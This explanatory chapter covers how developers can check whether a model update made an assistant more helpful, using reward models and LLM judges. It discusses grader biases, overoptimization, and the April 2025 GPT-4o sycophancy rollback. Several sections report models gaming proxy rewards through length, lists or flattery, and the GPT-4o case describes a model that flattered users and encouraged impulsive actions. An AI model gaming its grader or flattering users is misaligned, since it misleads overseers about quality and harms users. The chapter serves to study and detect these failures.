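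Kaplan's study of inference optimizations set a limit of 0.3 points on the acceptable loss, measured on the seven-point scale. A version of Qwen with 4-bit weights stayed within that limit. A 3-bit version lost 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step maths.

Statistics alone cannot determine how large a loss is acceptable. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, a loss of 0.05 reward points on a prompt means people would prefer the new answer slightly less than 49% of the time, which many developers might accept from a single update. But ten such losses would add up to 0.5, so it makes sense to compare each new model with a fixed older version as well as its immediate predecessor.

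Claims about groups need more data. If the 500 prompts form ten groups of 50, each group's 95% interval is about ±0.28. Testing every group for a fall at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent results. If every group must instead pass a non-inferiority test with 80% power, an unchanged model will pass all ten only 11% of the time. The developer could allow a wider margin for groups, or choose a few important groups beforehand and collect more prompts for those.

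A sample of prompts cannot show that an update made no request worse. If a developer sampled enough answers to be sure that none of 500 randomly chosen prompts had got worse, the 95% upper limit on the share of all requests that got worse would still be about 0.6%. For an assistant that receives a million requests a day, that is up to about 6,000 requests a day.

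## Whether a higher reward means a more helpful answer

A narrow confidence interval can establish that the average reward rose. To conclude that the answers became more helpful, a developer also needs three premises:

1. Raters usually prefer the more helpful of two answers.
2. The reward model predicts which answer raters would prefer.
3. It still does so when the updated model wrote one of the answers.

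Each premise holds only part of the time. Suppose raters pick the more helpful answer in 85% of cases, and the reward model picks the raters' choice in 70%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reward model picks the more helpful answer with probability

0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 64%,

where the second product covers the cases in which two mistakes cancel out.

Such a grader can still be useful if its errors favour neither model. If it picks the better answer with probability p, and the true win rate is w, then

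measured win rate = 50% + (2p − 1) × (w − 50%).

With p at 64%, a true win rate of 40% is measured as about 47%, which still indicates a loss but makes it look much smaller than it is. Errors that favour one model distort the result more. If the reward model likes long answers and the update made answers longer, the win rate moves in the updated model's favour. How often each premise fails therefore matters less than whether the update changed the answers in a way that those failures reward.

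### What raters agree on and what they overlook

People often disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and a separate group on about 77%. Zheng and colleagues found 81% agreement between people excluding ties, and 63% including them.

Disagreement between raters limits how well any grader can match individual votes. If each rater independently votes with the majority with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% then implies p is about 84%, assuming all comparisons are equally difficult. Even a grader that always picked the majority's choice would match a single vote only about 84% of the time.

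High agreement between raters does not prove that they are right, because they may have overlooked the same mistake. Raters can judge tone and layout at a glance but may need several minutes to find a factual error. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats Chatbot Arena votes as only a "silver standard", partly because the site's users may focus on surface features and miss qualities such as factuality.

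The first premise is a claim about construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers measure traits they can't observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

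The reviewers give harmlessness as an example of a contested concept, and helpfulness seems no easier to define. They recommend measuring the parts of a broad concept separately. For helpfulness, these parts might include correctness, completeness and tone. If an update made answers friendlier but less accurate, an overall preference score might not change, while separate ratings would show both effects.

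Combining several measures of the same quality can also help, as Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, but only if the measures have different faults. Kearns found that the common factor standard methods extract from many benchmarks largely reflected model size. Similarly, if five graders all favoured long answers, their average would too.

### How well graders predict preferences

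*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests the second premise directly with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. The benchmark contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena. In each vote, a user compared answers from two of 20 strong models. A grader earns a point when it picks the same answer as the user, and tied votes don't count.

A second part takes questions with checkable answers from five existing tests of knowledge, science, maths, programming and instruction following. The grader sees two answers by the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and has to pick the correct one. Guessing would score 50% on either part.

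| Grader | Type | Matches the user's vote | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | Reward model | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | Reward model | 64.6% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 67.3% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | LLM judge | 66.5% | 63% |

A group of LLM judges matched users' votes most often, at 68.6%. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from the users, since people also disagree with each other. That does not explain the errors in the last column, where one answer was wrong and even the best grader preferred it almost a third of the time.

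RewardBench 2, the test by Malik and colleagues, mostly bypasses the raters' preferences and asks whether reward models recognise particular good qualities. It has six parts:

- Factuality: the reward model has to find the one accurate answer among four. Two language models labelled the answers, and the researchers kept only labels on which both agreed.
- Precise instructions: one answer obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", and three don't.
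- Maths: one solution is correct.
- Safety: the reward model should favour compliance or refusal, whichever suits the request.
- Focus: three of the answers respond to a slightly altered prompt and so miss the point.
- Ties: for requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow, every correct answer should score above every incorrect one.

The results published with the benchmark in 2025 include these:

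| Part of the test | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), a reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Skywork model had the highest average score of any grader in the published ranking. It almost always recognised an off-topic answer, but it chose the wrong answer for a third of the precise instructions. A developer who relied on it could easily miss an update that made a model ignore word limits. Both benchmarks' published results predate the strongest models of 2026, so newer graders may do better.

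A reward model's high benchmark score predicts success at some tasks. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. However, all of these answers came from one language model, which had not been trained to raise its scores from the reward models.

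### When the updated model wrote the answers

Benchmarks usually test reward models on stored answers written earlier by other models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far accuracy on such answers carries over to the answers of one particular model. They trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback. The training pairs were stored answers for some prompts and answers sampled from Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, for the rest. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, labelled every pair in place of human raters.

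| Share of training prompts with Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on stored answers | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The reward model that did best on stored answers did worst on Pythia's. A developer who chose by the first column would pick a grader that is less than nine percentage points better than chance on the answers it has to judge. One likely reason is that two answers from the same model differ more subtly than answers from unrelated models. A baseline and its updated version also tend to write similar answers, so the second column is the better guide for a before-and-after check. But ArmoRM makes errors too, so the experiment measures how well the reward models matched ArmoRM's judgements and only indirectly how well they would predict people's choices.

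Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers and the language models' improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the improvement less well than accuracy on answer pairs built from the training prompts.

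These correlations may understate how well reward models evaluate responses, because training and evaluation use the scores differently. For example, Razin and colleagues compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. Training on the compressed scores was slow, because training depends on the differences between scores. In an evaluation, the compressed scores would have given exactly the same win rates as the originals, because their order was the same.

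Frick and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the whole argument. They had nine reward models each choose preferred answers to 8,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices. They then put the nine updated models and the original on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons that also included two other Llama models.

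Five of the updated models scored above the original. The best led by 38 points, which means people would prefer its answers to the original's about 55% of the time. The other four updated models scored two to six points below the original, well within the margin of error. Training towards higher reward therefore produced answers that people liked better with some reward models and no visible gain with others. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted these outcomes better than its average accuracy did, which is a reason to check a reward model separately on each kind of request.

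### Length, style and the AlpacaEval adjustment

Reward models can also learn which features people tend to prefer, then favour those features where they do not help. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both.

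For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Averaged over the five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the majority vote on 39.4% of the pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was about 15% for lists, because people liked the lists too. A grader that favours lists is therefore not always wrong, although models trained on its scores may learn to write lists everywhere.

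The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and disagreement about vagueness fell by 22.8 points. Scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed, which suggests that it detects these faults poorly.

For length, there is a widely used statistical correction. Dubois and colleagues developed it for AlpacaEval, to estimate what a model's win rate against the reference model would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. In a before-and-after check, the baseline can serve as the reference model. The calculation has four steps:

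1. For each prompt x, take the judge's preference and the length difference Δ, meaning the updated model's length minus the baseline's.
2. Divide Δ by its standard deviation s over all prompts and apply the function tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. The difference between 1,000 and 2,000 extra words then hardly matters.
3. Fit the formula P(updated answer preferred) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + ψ × γₓ) to the judge's preferences. Here θ is the updated model's general advantage, φ is the effect of length, γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.
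4. Remove the length term, calculate σ(θ + ψ × γₓ) for every prompt and average the results.

Dubois and colleagues estimated γₓ from the results of more than 120 models on their leaderboard. A developer with new prompts and only two models can't do this and would have to leave the term out.

Suppose the fit gives θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8, and on a typical prompt the updated answer is long enough for tanh(Δ/s) to be 0.5. The judge then prefers the updated answer with probability σ(−0.2 + 0.4), or 55%. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the apparent improvement becomes a loss.

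The correction works well against deliberate padding. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers was 64.3% when the researchers told it to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they told it to be concise. After the correction, the figures were 51.6% and 41.9%. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. However, that comparison involved 38 models of very different quality, so it is weak evidence that the corrected score can detect a small change from one update.

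The formula cannot distinguish padding from useful content. Suppose an update teaches an assistant to explain its spreadsheet formulas, which makes its answers both longer and better. The updated model will win more often on the prompts where its answers got longer, so the fit attributes the gain to φ, and the last step removes it. The corrected win rate would show no improvement even though users got better answers.

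Length correction can also hide damage. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that compared well with the reference answers and had a similar length. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because it treated the losses as an effect of length. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. The correction could similarly inflate the win rate of a model that stops after one sentence because of an update, as happened with the biomedical training by Shi and colleagues.

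It is therefore best to report both win rates. If they differ a lot, the developer should read some of the answers whose length changed most and check whether the added or missing text would have mattered to the user.

### Four answers to the egg question

A developer can test a grader before using it by writing answers whose order of quality is obvious. Here are four invented alternatives to the baseline's advice on boiling an egg (ten to twelve minutes, then cold water):

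| Type | Answer | Compared with the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | The same advice after two paragraphs on the history of eggs | Slightly worse |
| Flattering | "What a thoughtful question! You clearly care about cooking", then the same advice | No better |
| Confident error | "Exactly four minutes, every time." | Much worse |
| Terse | "Ten to twelve minutes." | Nearly as good |

A padded answer has a good chance of getting the higher reward. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the models preferred the wordier version about 60% of the time. The LLM judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. Controlling for length would probably help here, since the extra text adds nothing.

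Flattery is a greater danger with an LLM judge than with a reward model. The three LLM judges in the same study preferred the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. The reward models chose flattery about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the majority's on 40.6% of those pairs. That is only a little better than the 50% expected from two graders who each choose flattery half the time, independently of each other. Length control does not help much, because a compliment takes only a few words.

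The correctness results from Frick and colleagues give some idea of the risk from the confident error, although a wrong boiling time is probably easier to spot than a wrong step in a hard maths problem. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) suggests how reward models miss such errors. It studied models trained to recognise correct maths solutions. When one of them chose from 16 solutions to each problem, an average of 66.5% of its choices were correct over four tests. With the question deleted, the figure was still 66.1%, compared with 64.4% without any selection.

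The reward model apparently scored solutions mostly on their internal consistency. It did use the question when there was one, since changing its numbers greatly changed the scores. The answer "exactly four minutes" contradicts nothing in the egg question, so a grader could reject it only by knowing how long eggs take to cook.

The reward model may well mark the terse answer down too far. The LLM judge behind AlpacaEval gave GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers a win rate of 22.9%, even though the instructions had asked for all the necessary information. Xu and colleagues shortened maths solutions in several ways and found that keeping only the final answer changed the reward most. However, they measured only the size of the change, not its direction, and removing the working from a maths solution takes away more than removing the explanation from an egg timing.

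A single egg question is weak evidence, but a developer could run the same test on 50 prompts in an afternoon. If the grader often ranks confident errors above terse correct answers, the developer should not use it for factual questions. If its only fault is giving higher scores to answers that compliment the user, it may be good enough for evaluating an update that did not change the assistant's tone.

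### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, real users' approval proved a misleading measure of helpfulness. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

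Before the launch, the company had this evidence:

| Check | Result before launch |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including chat quality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

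The expert testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had to choose between a few people's impressions and positive numbers, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

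The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people and also encouraged them to act impulsively. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

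OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before release. Its second post, on 2 May, described the tests and the decision to launch.

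The first premise failed most clearly. A person who asks whether to quit a job may press thumbs-up when told the plan is brilliant, then regret the decision a month later. A reward model that predicted those clicks perfectly would have made the problem worse. OpenAI did not publish its scores or describe the graders behind its offline tests, so it is unclear whether a reward model or an LLM judge also rated the sycophantic answers higher.

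In the May post, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of them is testers' judgement.

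## Grading a model with the reward model that trained it, or a similar one

A developer who has trained a model to raise a reward model's score can reuse that reward model to grade the model's answers to held-out prompts at almost no cost. The prompts are new, but over thousands of attempts in training the model may have learned to give the kinds of answers that this reward model overrates. A similar reward model may overrate them too.

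### Meta's checks on Llama 2

In 2023, Meta trained five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model on human feedback. In each round, it compared several candidates using scores from its latest reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used human evaluation only for the major versions, to save time and money.

Meta had good reason to trust its own reward models. On held-out comparisons by Meta's annotators, the helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer 63.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4. Its accuracy was 80.7% when annotators found one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Two versions of the same model probably produce many pairs of answers that are this hard to tell apart.

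Meta was also aware of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It therefore compared its reward models with other graders:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale | Higher rewards generally went with higher ratings |
| A more general reward model, trained on public preference data, scored the models too | No divergence from Meta's own reward models so far |
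| GPT-4 compared the answers with ChatGPT's | A smaller lead than Meta's reward models gave, but a win rate above 60% for the latest version |
| People compared the answers with ChatGPT's for helpfulness | The largest model won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5% |

With ties counted as half, the human win rate is about 52%. GPT-4 and the reward models graded a validation set of 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts, while people judged about 4,000 other prompts, none of which involved coding or reasoning. The lead was smaller with more independent graders, but the gap between GPT-4 and people could come from the prompts, the graders or both.

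Meta's reward models and GPT-4 graded the same prompts, but the smaller lead in GPT-4's judgements does not prove that the reward models were biased. A grader that makes more random mistakes also gives win rates closer to 50%. The agreement with the general reward model is weak evidence too, because Meta's helpfulness reward model had learned partly from public preference data and the two may have shared some errors.

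Reading the answers showed that the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines in poems, even though the scores had been rising. Meta had trained it only on answers sampled from the second version, and fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

Meta's last check came closest to a before-and-after comparison by people. In the next round of annotation, annotators compared answers from the new and previous versions while producing training data that Meta needed anyway.

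### A large reward model in place of people

Human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout a training run, so Gao and colleagues simulated them. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

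They then optimized answers against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Formulas with two constants fit the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R as the gain in gold score,

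best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how much overoptimization reduces that gain. Both can depend on the proxy's size and training data. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

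Setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which further optimization starts to do harm. For best-of-n, this is d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone by twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it is d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance, if the formula still holds there. The training reward keeps rising past this point, so a developer who watches only that reward will not see the harm begin.

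A penalty on KL divergence did not solve the problem. The gold score at any given divergence was about the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### When half of the gain is error

Part of the problem arises from selection alone. Suppose the proxy's score X̂ is the true quality X plus an independent error Z. Choosing answers with a high X̂ favours answers with high quality and also answers with a lucky error. If both are normally distributed, the expected true quality of an answer with score x̂ is

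E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and both average zero and have equal variance. An answer that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 2 × ½ = 1, so on average only half of the apparent gain is real.

The same assumptions show what a different grader would report. Give it errors as large as the proxy's, with a correlation of ρ between the two sets of errors. For answers that the proxy scored 2, its average score will be

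1 + ρ.

With ρ = 1, the grader measures a gain of 2, the same as the proxy. With ρ = 0.5, it measures 1.5, which is still 50% more than the true gain of 1. With ρ = 0, it measures the true gain on average, although it is no more accurate than the proxy on any single answer. Even a less accurate grader would measure a gain of 1 on average if its errors were independent and averaged zero, but it would need more prompts to do so precisely. A reward model's high accuracy on stored answers, which Meta's reward models had, is therefore not enough reason to use it to grade the model it trained.

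Regressional Goodhart can shrink a gain but never reverse it, because expected quality in the formula always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra text stops helping. Correcting for length can expose this bias, but it won't expose biases that nobody has thought of.

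The experiment uses a gold reward model in place of human labels, so it doesn't measure one source of error, the difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want. That difference was the main problem with the GPT-4o update, which users seemed to like in testing.

### How much training the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data reduced overoptimization, but they found no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified mathematical setting they prove that the true gain can be no larger than roughly

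σ × √(2 × min{K, log(pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing more divergence can improve the answers until K reaches log(pM). Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to support a larger gain, so any further measured gain must be error.

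Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. If p is 1, doubling the useful divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. So a divergence that is safe with one reward model can be excessive with another.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when they did. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well, so the shape remains somewhat uncertain. They tested best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, but did not train a model on the rewards or use human preferences. The formula is a reason to be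 suspicious of large gains from a reward model trained on little data, but it is not yet a reliable rule for when to stop.

Fresh data can help a reward model more than the total number of comparisons suggests. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimization as a mismatch between the old model's answers, which the reward model learns from, and the answers it has to score, which differ from them more and more as training continues. Retraining the reward model during the run, with more weight on the old answers that the current model would be likely to write, improved results in summarization and chat.

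Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of collecting new labels in k rounds. If each round covers an equal share of the distance d and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log(d/k)),

so the peak comes k times further from the starting model. This can hold only up to some number of rounds. Meta collected new preference data every week for a similar reason, and suggested that this may explain why its reward models had not diverged from the general one.

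Some training rewards stay accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose stated confidence served as the reward for a small Qwen model. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy. The run was short and the questions had an answer key, so the result may not extend to long training on open-ended requests. The researchers could also use the answer key to check the reward at every step, which a developer testing helpfulness can't do.

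### Reward models that agree until training begins

Gao and colleagues used artificial labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, continuing a conversation helpfully and summarizing Reddit posts. For the third, summarizing news articles without factual errors, they trained the reward models on labels for whether one text follows from another.

They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for every task and size. A larger model, T5-XXL, served only as a grader. Within each group of 25, accuracy on familiar data hardly varied:

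| Reward model | Helpful conversation | Reddit summaries | Factual summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million parameters | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |
| T5-XXL, the grader | 71.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |

The 25 reward models in each group would have scored nearly the same on a benchmark. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 conversation replies or Reddit summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

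Each reward model also gave its own winners the highest scores. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored these winners somewhat lower, and those from other pretraining runs scored them much lower. Larger models showed the same gap. A developer who trains a second reward model from the same pretrained one will therefore detect only part of the inflation.

As the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to summarize Reddit posts, pairs of reward models agreed less and less on how to rank its outputs, especially when the penalty on KL divergence was small. Reward models from different pretraining runs again disagreed more than those from the same run.

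Eisenstein and colleagues then graded the trained models with T5-XXL, which was trained on the same preference data as the training reward models, and with PaLM-2-Large, an LLM judge that was not trained on those data. PaLM-2-Large compared each answer with the starting model's answer in both orders. T5-XXL's scores showed some damage, since they sometimes fell while the training reward rose. The LLM judge's results showed more, with win rates that declined as the models moved further from the starting model. The researchers concluded that a grader trained on the same preference data can overestimate the results.

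The two graders also differ in size, model family and method, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of shared data. But a judge's bias toward its own model family is an unlikely explanation. In the conversation task, the trained model was itself a small PaLM-2, so such a bias should have made the damage look smaller.

### Why several reward models can share a mistake

If different reward models make different mistakes, combining them should help. Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models in ensembles of five, using the mean, median, or minimum score, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement. The choice of formula usually made little difference.

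Whether the five reward models came from the same pretraining run mattered more. In one test, 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the best of several Reddit summaries, and T5-XXL compared the chosen summaries with the starting model's. The average win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five pretraining runs. Under reinforcement learning, T5-XXL's scores also fell least often with ensembles from different runs.

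The ensembles failed when all their members shared the same bias. In the conversation data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, so the raters showed no preference for lists. During reinforcement learning, the share of replies that were lists rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models, and with the ensemble of all five. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

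An ensemble of reward models is most useful for answers similar to those it was trained on, where its members disagree about difficult cases. Training can lead the model being graded to produce very different answers that all the members score wrongly in the same way, so their agreement can be mistaken for confidence.

People often like lists, so an increase in lists doesn't prove that the replies got worse. But a grader from the same group would have scored the change as an improvement whether or not users wanted it. Developers can look for such habits without a grader by comparing the number of lists, the length of replies and how often replies begin with the same words before and after the update.

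### Separating the trainer from the grader

The simplest way to keep the grading reward model separate from the training one is to split the preference data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) divided Anthropic's data into two equal halves and trained a reward model on each. They used one reward model to train a language model and the other to test it. The two scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the training reward model gave the higher score.

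Training the two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons keeps them from sharing errors specific to one half, but they can still share errors that come from their common pretraining or raters. Bai and colleagues note that the two may fail in the same way, and Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this design may therefore understate the damage.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) studies the same problem outside language models. An organization chooses a course of action from data, then uses a predictive model to estimate how well it will work. The estimate tends to be too high because options that look better than they are by chance are more likely to be chosen. Using separate data to choose the action, train the predictive model and test the result makes the choice independent of the evaluation. But the final estimate is right only if the predictions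 are also unbiased, which splitting the data doesn't guarantee.

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare stages of a training run. The reward model had predicted a much larger improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Overoptimization explained only part of this gap. The reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the models for several turns. When the researchers applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, much of the gap disappeared. As with Llama 2, a comparison between a reward model and people is hard to interpret unless both grade the same answers.

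*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used a crossed design with two LLM judges, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B. Each judge scored a collection of attempts at tasks, such as updating a patient's medication, that involved simulated tools. Plaut trained some models on GPT-5 mini's preferences and had Qwen grade them, and trained the others on Qwen's preferences and had GPT-5 mini grade them. The 72 test tasks were separate from the 72 training tasks.

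Under this stricter grading, 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. Only the judge that wasn't used to train a model graded it, so the results don't show how much the training judge would have inflated the model's score. Both judges used the same instructions, so a flaw in the instructions could affect both. "Helpful" here meant completing the task, even by unsafe means, which is narrower than general helpfulness.

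A developer with two graders, only one of which was used in training, can measure the inflation by scoring every model with both. If the gain is twice as large with the training grader, the smaller figure is safer to report. Reward models have different scales, so the comparison between them should use win rates.

Grading again with a different model sometimes confirms the original result. Shang and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of their trained models. The overall trends were similar when they replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model or with a GPT judge that compared each trained model with its starting version.

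### LLM judges as trainers

Long training can also backfire when an LLM judge supplies the preferences. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories. A smaller Qwen3 judge repeatedly chose between two new stories by the current model, which then learned from the choice. The final grades came from a "gold" judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on readers' votes from Reddit. The gold judge also labelled the smaller judges' training data.

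In one run, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict trained a story-writing model of the same size. The story-writing model's Elo rating from the gold judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460 of training. That 302-point gap means the gold judge would prefer stories from the version at the peak about 85% of the time.

Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on stored stories, but the gold judge rated the story-writing models trained by verdict-only judges higher in seven of eight comparisons. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, and the researchers suggest that preferences it shared with the other verdict-only judges could explain part of this advantage, though they did not test this. When a much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the model trained by the verdict-only judge 42 times (52.5%), which is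 too close to 50% to settle the question.

A high gold rating also did not mean that the stories were varied. In one case, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a model began with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, which a person will notice after reading twenty in a row.

### Degrees of independence

The following table ranks possible graders from least to most independent of the training reward model.

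| Grader | What it still shares with the training reward model |
|---|---|
| The training reward model itself | Everything, including accidental errors |
| A copy fine-tuned with another random seed | The pretrained model and the preference data |
| A copy fine-tuned on the other half of the data | The pretrained model, the raters and the kinds of prompt |
| A reward model from another pretraining run, trained on the same data | The raters' habits and the gaps in the data |
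| A reward model or LLM judge with a different pretrained model and different preference data | Tastes common to many graders, such as a liking for long answers |
| People who rate the new answers | Human blind spots, which the original raters may also have had |

The order in the middle is partly a guess. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that a new pretraining run makes reward models more independent than a new fine-tuning seed does, but neither they nor Bai and colleagues compared a new pretraining run with a split of the data. A different brand name is also weak evidence of independence, because many open reward models were trained on the same public preference datasets, and some learned from labels that another model produced.

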